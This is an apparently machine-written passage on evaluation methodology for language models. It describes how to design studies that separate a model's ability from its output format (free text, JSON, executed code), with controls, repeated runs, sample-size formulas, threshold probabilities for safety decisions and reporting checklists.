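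Averaging is easier to defend across repeated runs than across channels. A user can test each channel on a few problems with known answers and keep using the best one. But someone with eight different predictions for a new problem may have no way to tell which is best.

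## How would an evaluator run a study that separates the two?

An evaluator can separate ability from output channel by giving the same models the same problems in several channels, then adding conditions that each change one thing. Harmless problems are the best place to start, because models seldom refuse them and the evaluator can publish them for others to check. Channel effects may differ in size on hazardous problems, but harmless problems will still expose faults such as a scorer that rejects correct answers because of their punctuation.

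### The protocol

The example here uses three traits (planning, arithmetic and reading) and three channels (free text, JSON and a Python program that a computer runs).

1. Decide whether the score will support a claim about the model without tools, in a particular harness or in its best channel. The evaluator must also choose between a claim about these exact problems and one about all problems like them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Two models can differ reliably on the first but not on the second, because another set of problems might have favoured the other model.
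2. Choose at least three traits and three channels. Two of each yield six correlations between tests, but the full factor model has ten unknowns: two loadings for each of four tests, a correlation between the traits and a correlation between the channels. The data can't determine that many. Three of each yield 36 correlations for 24 unknowns, which is enough in principle, though the solution may still be unstable.
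3. Write problems that every channel can express. A planning problem might ask in what order a van should visit six villages with different opening hours. An arithmetic problem might ask what a recipe costs when scaled up for 35 guests, and a reading problem which train in a timetable takes bicycles. Each answer is short enough for the last line of a prose reply, a JSON field or a program's output. A model can also work out the answer first and write a program that only prints it, so the evaluator should count such programs separately.
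4. Write several variants of each problem with different names and numbers, and set some problems aside, with all their variants, for adjusting the prompts. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network for AI evaluation, warns that tuning prompts on the problems used for the final results is among the most common and serious mistakes.
5. Match the conditions. Every channel should get the same problem text, the same reasoning setting and the same number of attempts at improving its prompt. The token limit should be high enough that almost no answer reaches it in any channel. The evaluator should also run the channels side by side. Fan ran some comparisons at different times, and GPT-4o mini's free-text score varied by up to about six points between batches.
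6. Score content apart from format. One score records whether the answer is right, however the model wrote it. The other records whether the software would have accepted the reply as it stood. Removing brackets and markup before grading helps to keep the grader from favouring a channel.
7. Run everything at least three times, and log each result as correct, wrong, refused, badly formatted, cut off or lost to a harness error.

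The reasoning setting in step 5 matters because it affects some traits far more than others. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. When they lowered the reasoning setting of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for consistently correct answers fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks. If an evaluator allowed less reasoning in JSON than in prose, JSON could appear to harm arithmetic but not other abilities.

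Recording refusals separately from wrong answers matters even when refusals are rare. In Kelly and colleagues' study, 95 per cent of failed runs were wrong answers and only 3 per cent were refusals. But Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6 per cent of its runs, and this alone lowered its consistency score from 67.4 to 63.0.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a larger distortion. Messing tested several wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. One wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran too long and were cut off. With that wording excluded, prompt differences accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance in the estimated score. If it had been included and the cut-off replies counted as wrong, the share would have risen to 70 per cent.

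### Controls that change one thing

Suppose a model gets these invented scores on the arithmetic problems. Except in the fourth row, they count every correct answer, whatever its format.

| Condition | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Free text | 80 |
| Prose with the same content as the JSON | 77 |
| JSON | 70 |
| JSON, counting only valid replies | 64 |
| Free text, then converted to JSON | 79 |
| Program, worked through by the model | 81 |
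| The same program, run by a computer | 93 |

The prose control is the one Fan used. The extra content lowers the score from 80 to 77, the notation lowers it to 70, and invalid syntax lowers it to 64. An evaluator who compared only the first and fourth rows would see a 16-point drop but could not tell how much each factor contributed.

The prose and JSON conditions never match perfectly. Even Fan's prose instructions were shorter than the JSON ones (1,280 characters against 1,774). The evaluator should therefore report the lengths of the instructions and replies in both conditions.

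Converting a finished free-text answer to JSON recovers 9 of the 10 points lost when the model answers directly in JSON. For a fair test, the converted answer must follow the same schema as the direct one. The conversion should also happen in a new conversation that contains the free-text answer but not the problem, so that the model can't solve the problem again.

Better format instructions can't replace this control. When Lee and colleagues added worked examples and a description of the format to their prompts, most of the loss remained.

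A new conversation also helps when the model works through a program, because a model that gets the program and its inputs but not the original problem has to follow the program. The 12-point gap between 81 and 93 then comes from execution. The gap between 80 and 81 is harder to interpret, because it combines any benefit of thinking in code with any mistakes in translating the problem into a program.

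### What repeated runs add

With only one run per channel, a problem can appear to show a channel effect when there is none. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly five times out of six in both free text and JSON. If the runs are independent, one answer will be right and the other wrong about 28 per cent of the time (2 × 5/6 × 1/6).

Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and used two measures to separate what a model can do at least once from what it does every time. If c of n runs are correct, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to pick four runs out of n, then:

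chance that at least one of four runs is correct = 1 − C(n − c, 4) ÷ C(n, 4)

chance that all four are correct = C(c, 4) ÷ C(n, 4)

With five correct runs out of six, the first measure is 100 per cent and the second is 5 ÷ 15, or 33 per cent. A model that gets six out of six in free text and five out of six in JSON has shown the ability in both channels, but it is less reliable in JSON. The first measure is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions because a model guessing among four options has a 68 per cent chance of being right at least once in four tries.

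Question variants make the second measure stricter. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into 136 families, each with an original and three variants, and calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single runs but by 29.4 points on this measure. On average, about half of the models' shortfall came from questions they failed in all six runs, and half from questions they sometimes got right.

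An evaluator would also need to test more than one wording of the prompt. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos or rewording them. A single change reordered the models in 63 per cent of cases, though some of this reordering may be noise between runs, because the study ran each version only once. Testing two or three wordings in each channel, with several runs of each, would show whether a difference comes from JSON or from one particular JSON prompt.

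### How many models, problems and runs?

Of the things the study needs, a large enough set of models is the hardest to get. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, reports that a study with 67 independent units has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.34. By the same type of calculation, a study needs about 31 models to have that chance of detecting a correlation of 0.49.

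Comparing two correlations takes far more models. Confirming that tool calls fail in the invented matrix (0.605 against 0.49) would take about 525 independent models, using a standard test for correlations that share a variable. Averaging over several traits would reduce the number, but not to a few dozen. With 30 models, an evaluator can detect a channel that has almost nothing in common with the others, but can't tell which of two similar correlations is larger.

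Problems are easier to add, and giving the same ones in both channels makes them go further. Let D be the share of problems on which two channels disagree, and Δ the true difference in accuracy. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number of problems is about:

7.85 × (D − Δ²) ÷ Δ²

The next table assumes that the channels disagree on 20 per cent of problems and that the model scores 70 per cent in the better channel.

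| True difference | Same problems in both channels | Different problems, number per channel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 350 |
| 5 points | 620 | 1,370 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 8,400 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested this kind of calculation in simulations. With the recommended number of problems, the chance of detecting the difference was between 79.6 and 82.7 per cent, close to the intended 80.

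Variants of a problem provide slightly less information than the same number of new problems. For the 12 best models in Kelly and colleagues' study, results within a family of variants correlated at only 0.09 to 0.20, so four variants were worth about 2.5 to 3.1 unrelated problems. If differences between channels are similarly correlated within families, an evaluator using 150 families of four variants (600 problems) could detect a difference of about 6 points overall, or about 10 to 11 points for one of three traits.

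Whether to add runs or problems depends on which of the two contributes more noise. For MMLU, Messing found that running each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls to add questions first and then wordings. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an example in which more responses per question lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 per cent. Extra runs are most useful when the evaluator has no more problems to add or the model's answers vary a lot between runs.

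Messing proposes running a small pilot that crosses all the factors, then using generalizability theory to predict the error of larger designs. In a safety test with language models as judges, using three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost of the basic design. Using five wordings, three judges and eight runs would cut it by a further 5 per cent, at 120 times the cost of the basic design.

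More data from a single set-up can make a result more misleading. In Messing's simulation with one judge and one wording, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 78 per cent of the time with 2,000 comparisons, because they had narrowed around the average for that one set-up. Messing advises against treating output format as just another wording, because changing it may change what the test measures. Output format should be a separate factor in the design.

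Harnesses can also cause error. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 trials from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line. The trials covered 17 models in six harnesses. The advantage that a harness gave to particular models had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so two equally able models tested in a single harness could differ by almost 10 points (1.96 × 3.5 × √2) for that reason alone.

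### With one new model

An evaluator who has only one new model can't calculate correlations across models, so they can't estimate trait variance or method variance. They can correlate the model's right and wrong answers in the two channels across problems, but this shows only whether the same problems are hard in both channels, not whether models would rank the same in both.

An evaluator can run all the controls with one model, because each control compares the model's answers to the same problems under two conditions. These paired differences are enough to answer many practical questions. For example, if the model scores 80 in free text and 70 in JSON, the evaluator can estimate how much of the 10-point loss comes from the content, the notation, and doing both at once.

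The evaluator can also test whether the channel affects some traits more than others, with a statistical model such as:

log-odds of a correct answer = channel + trait + channel × trait + problem + run

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The channel × trait term measures how much the channel's effect differs between traits. Tong and colleagues fitted a similar model to their three routes, with task difficulty in place of the trait. Detecting a five-point difference between the losses on two traits takes about 1,240 problems per trait under the table's assumptions, about twice as many as detecting a five-point loss on one trait.

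Whether one trait falls more than another can depend on the scale. A fall from 90 to 80 per cent and a fall from 50 to 31 per cent are almost equal in log-odds, but the second is nearly twice as large in percentage points. Reporting both scales keeps readers from mistaking an effect of the scale for a special weakness in one trait.

Running two or three older models through the same protocol would show whether the new model's loss is unusual, but not whether the channel changes how models rank in general.

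### A score below a threshold

Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model with a true score above 50, and a new model scores 42. With one channel, the standard error is 10 points. If 42 is instead the average of three channels with independent errors of that size, the standard error is 10 ÷ √3, or about 5.8 points.

Assume that the errors follow a normal curve and that the evaluator had no reason beforehand to favour any true score over another (a flat prior). The chance that the model's true average across channels exceeds the threshold is then:

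1 − Φ((50 − 42) ÷ standard error)

Φ is the share of the normal curve that lies below a given value. The result is about 21 per cent with one channel and 8 per cent with three.

If the errors in the three channels correlate at 0.5, as they might for JSON and tool calls, the standard error is 8.2 and the chance is 16 per cent. The prior matters less than this correlation in this example. If earlier models led the evaluator to expect a score of 48, give or take 10 points, the chance would be 24 per cent with one channel and 10 per cent with three independent ones.

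Neither figure sets an upper bound on how well the model might do in its best channel, because both describe an average. Scores of 34, 38 and 54 also average 42, and the third is above the threshold. More runs in the same three channels would make the average more precise but would not lower the 54.

Untested channels are a further risk. Suppose the true average is exactly 42 and the 10 points come entirely from lasting differences between channels. Each untested channel then has a 21 per cent chance of being above 50, and there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one of five is. Evaluators therefore need to search for better channels before they can rule out dangerous performance.

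### What to report, and the cost

Of the 628 papers Anand checked, only 17 to 20 per cent stated whether the evaluation ran more than once. A report on a channel study needs at least the following entries, shown with example values for an invented model.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Unaided arithmetic, on problems like these |
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of the runs |
| Problems | 50 families of 4 variants per trait, none used for tuning |
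| Settings | Full prompts, high reasoning, limit of 16,000 tokens |
| Runs | 3 per problem and condition |
| Scores | Every trait in every channel, with intervals |
| Paired difference | JSON minus free text: −10 points (−17 to −3) |
| Controls | Content −3, notation −7; conversion recovers 9 |
| Failures in JSON | Refused 0.3%, bad format 8%, cut off 0.2%, harness 0% |
| Best channel | Program run by a computer: 93, then 91 on new problems |
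| Not tested | Tool calls, images, tasks longer than one reply |

NAAIMES also recommends keeping the full logs and recording the version of the evaluation code. Another evaluator can use the logs to rescore the answers if a grading rule turns out to be wrong.

The example uses 600 problems. Each problem takes six calls per run, one for each condition that needs a new reply from the model, so three runs take 10,800 calls per model. Assuming 3 cents per call, the study would cost about $320 for one model and $9,700 for 30 models.

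Writing good problems may take more work than running them. Kelly and colleagues began their final checks with 315 families and kept 136. They dropped 64 because fewer than three of four people solved the original question, and 115 because of problems such as ambiguity or wrong answers. At that rate, an evaluator would need to draft about 350 families to get 150 usable ones. The number may be lower, because Kelly and colleagues had selected questions that at least one model got wrong, which probably raised the share of faulty questions.

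Agents that take many steps are much more expensive to test. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) studied 27 series of attempts by language models to improve the software around a game-playing agent. Running every evaluation ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000 to the cost. Even unlimited repeats would have lowered the smallest detectable improvement only from about 6.7 points to 5.9, because the series differed so much from one another. A study with 126 series and no repeats would have cost about $85,000 and could have detected an improvement of about 3 points.

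NAAIMES does not specify which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. For a study of output channels, the cheapest useful addition is probably to run the same problems with free-text answers, then read the replies to problems the model got right in one channel and wrong in the other.
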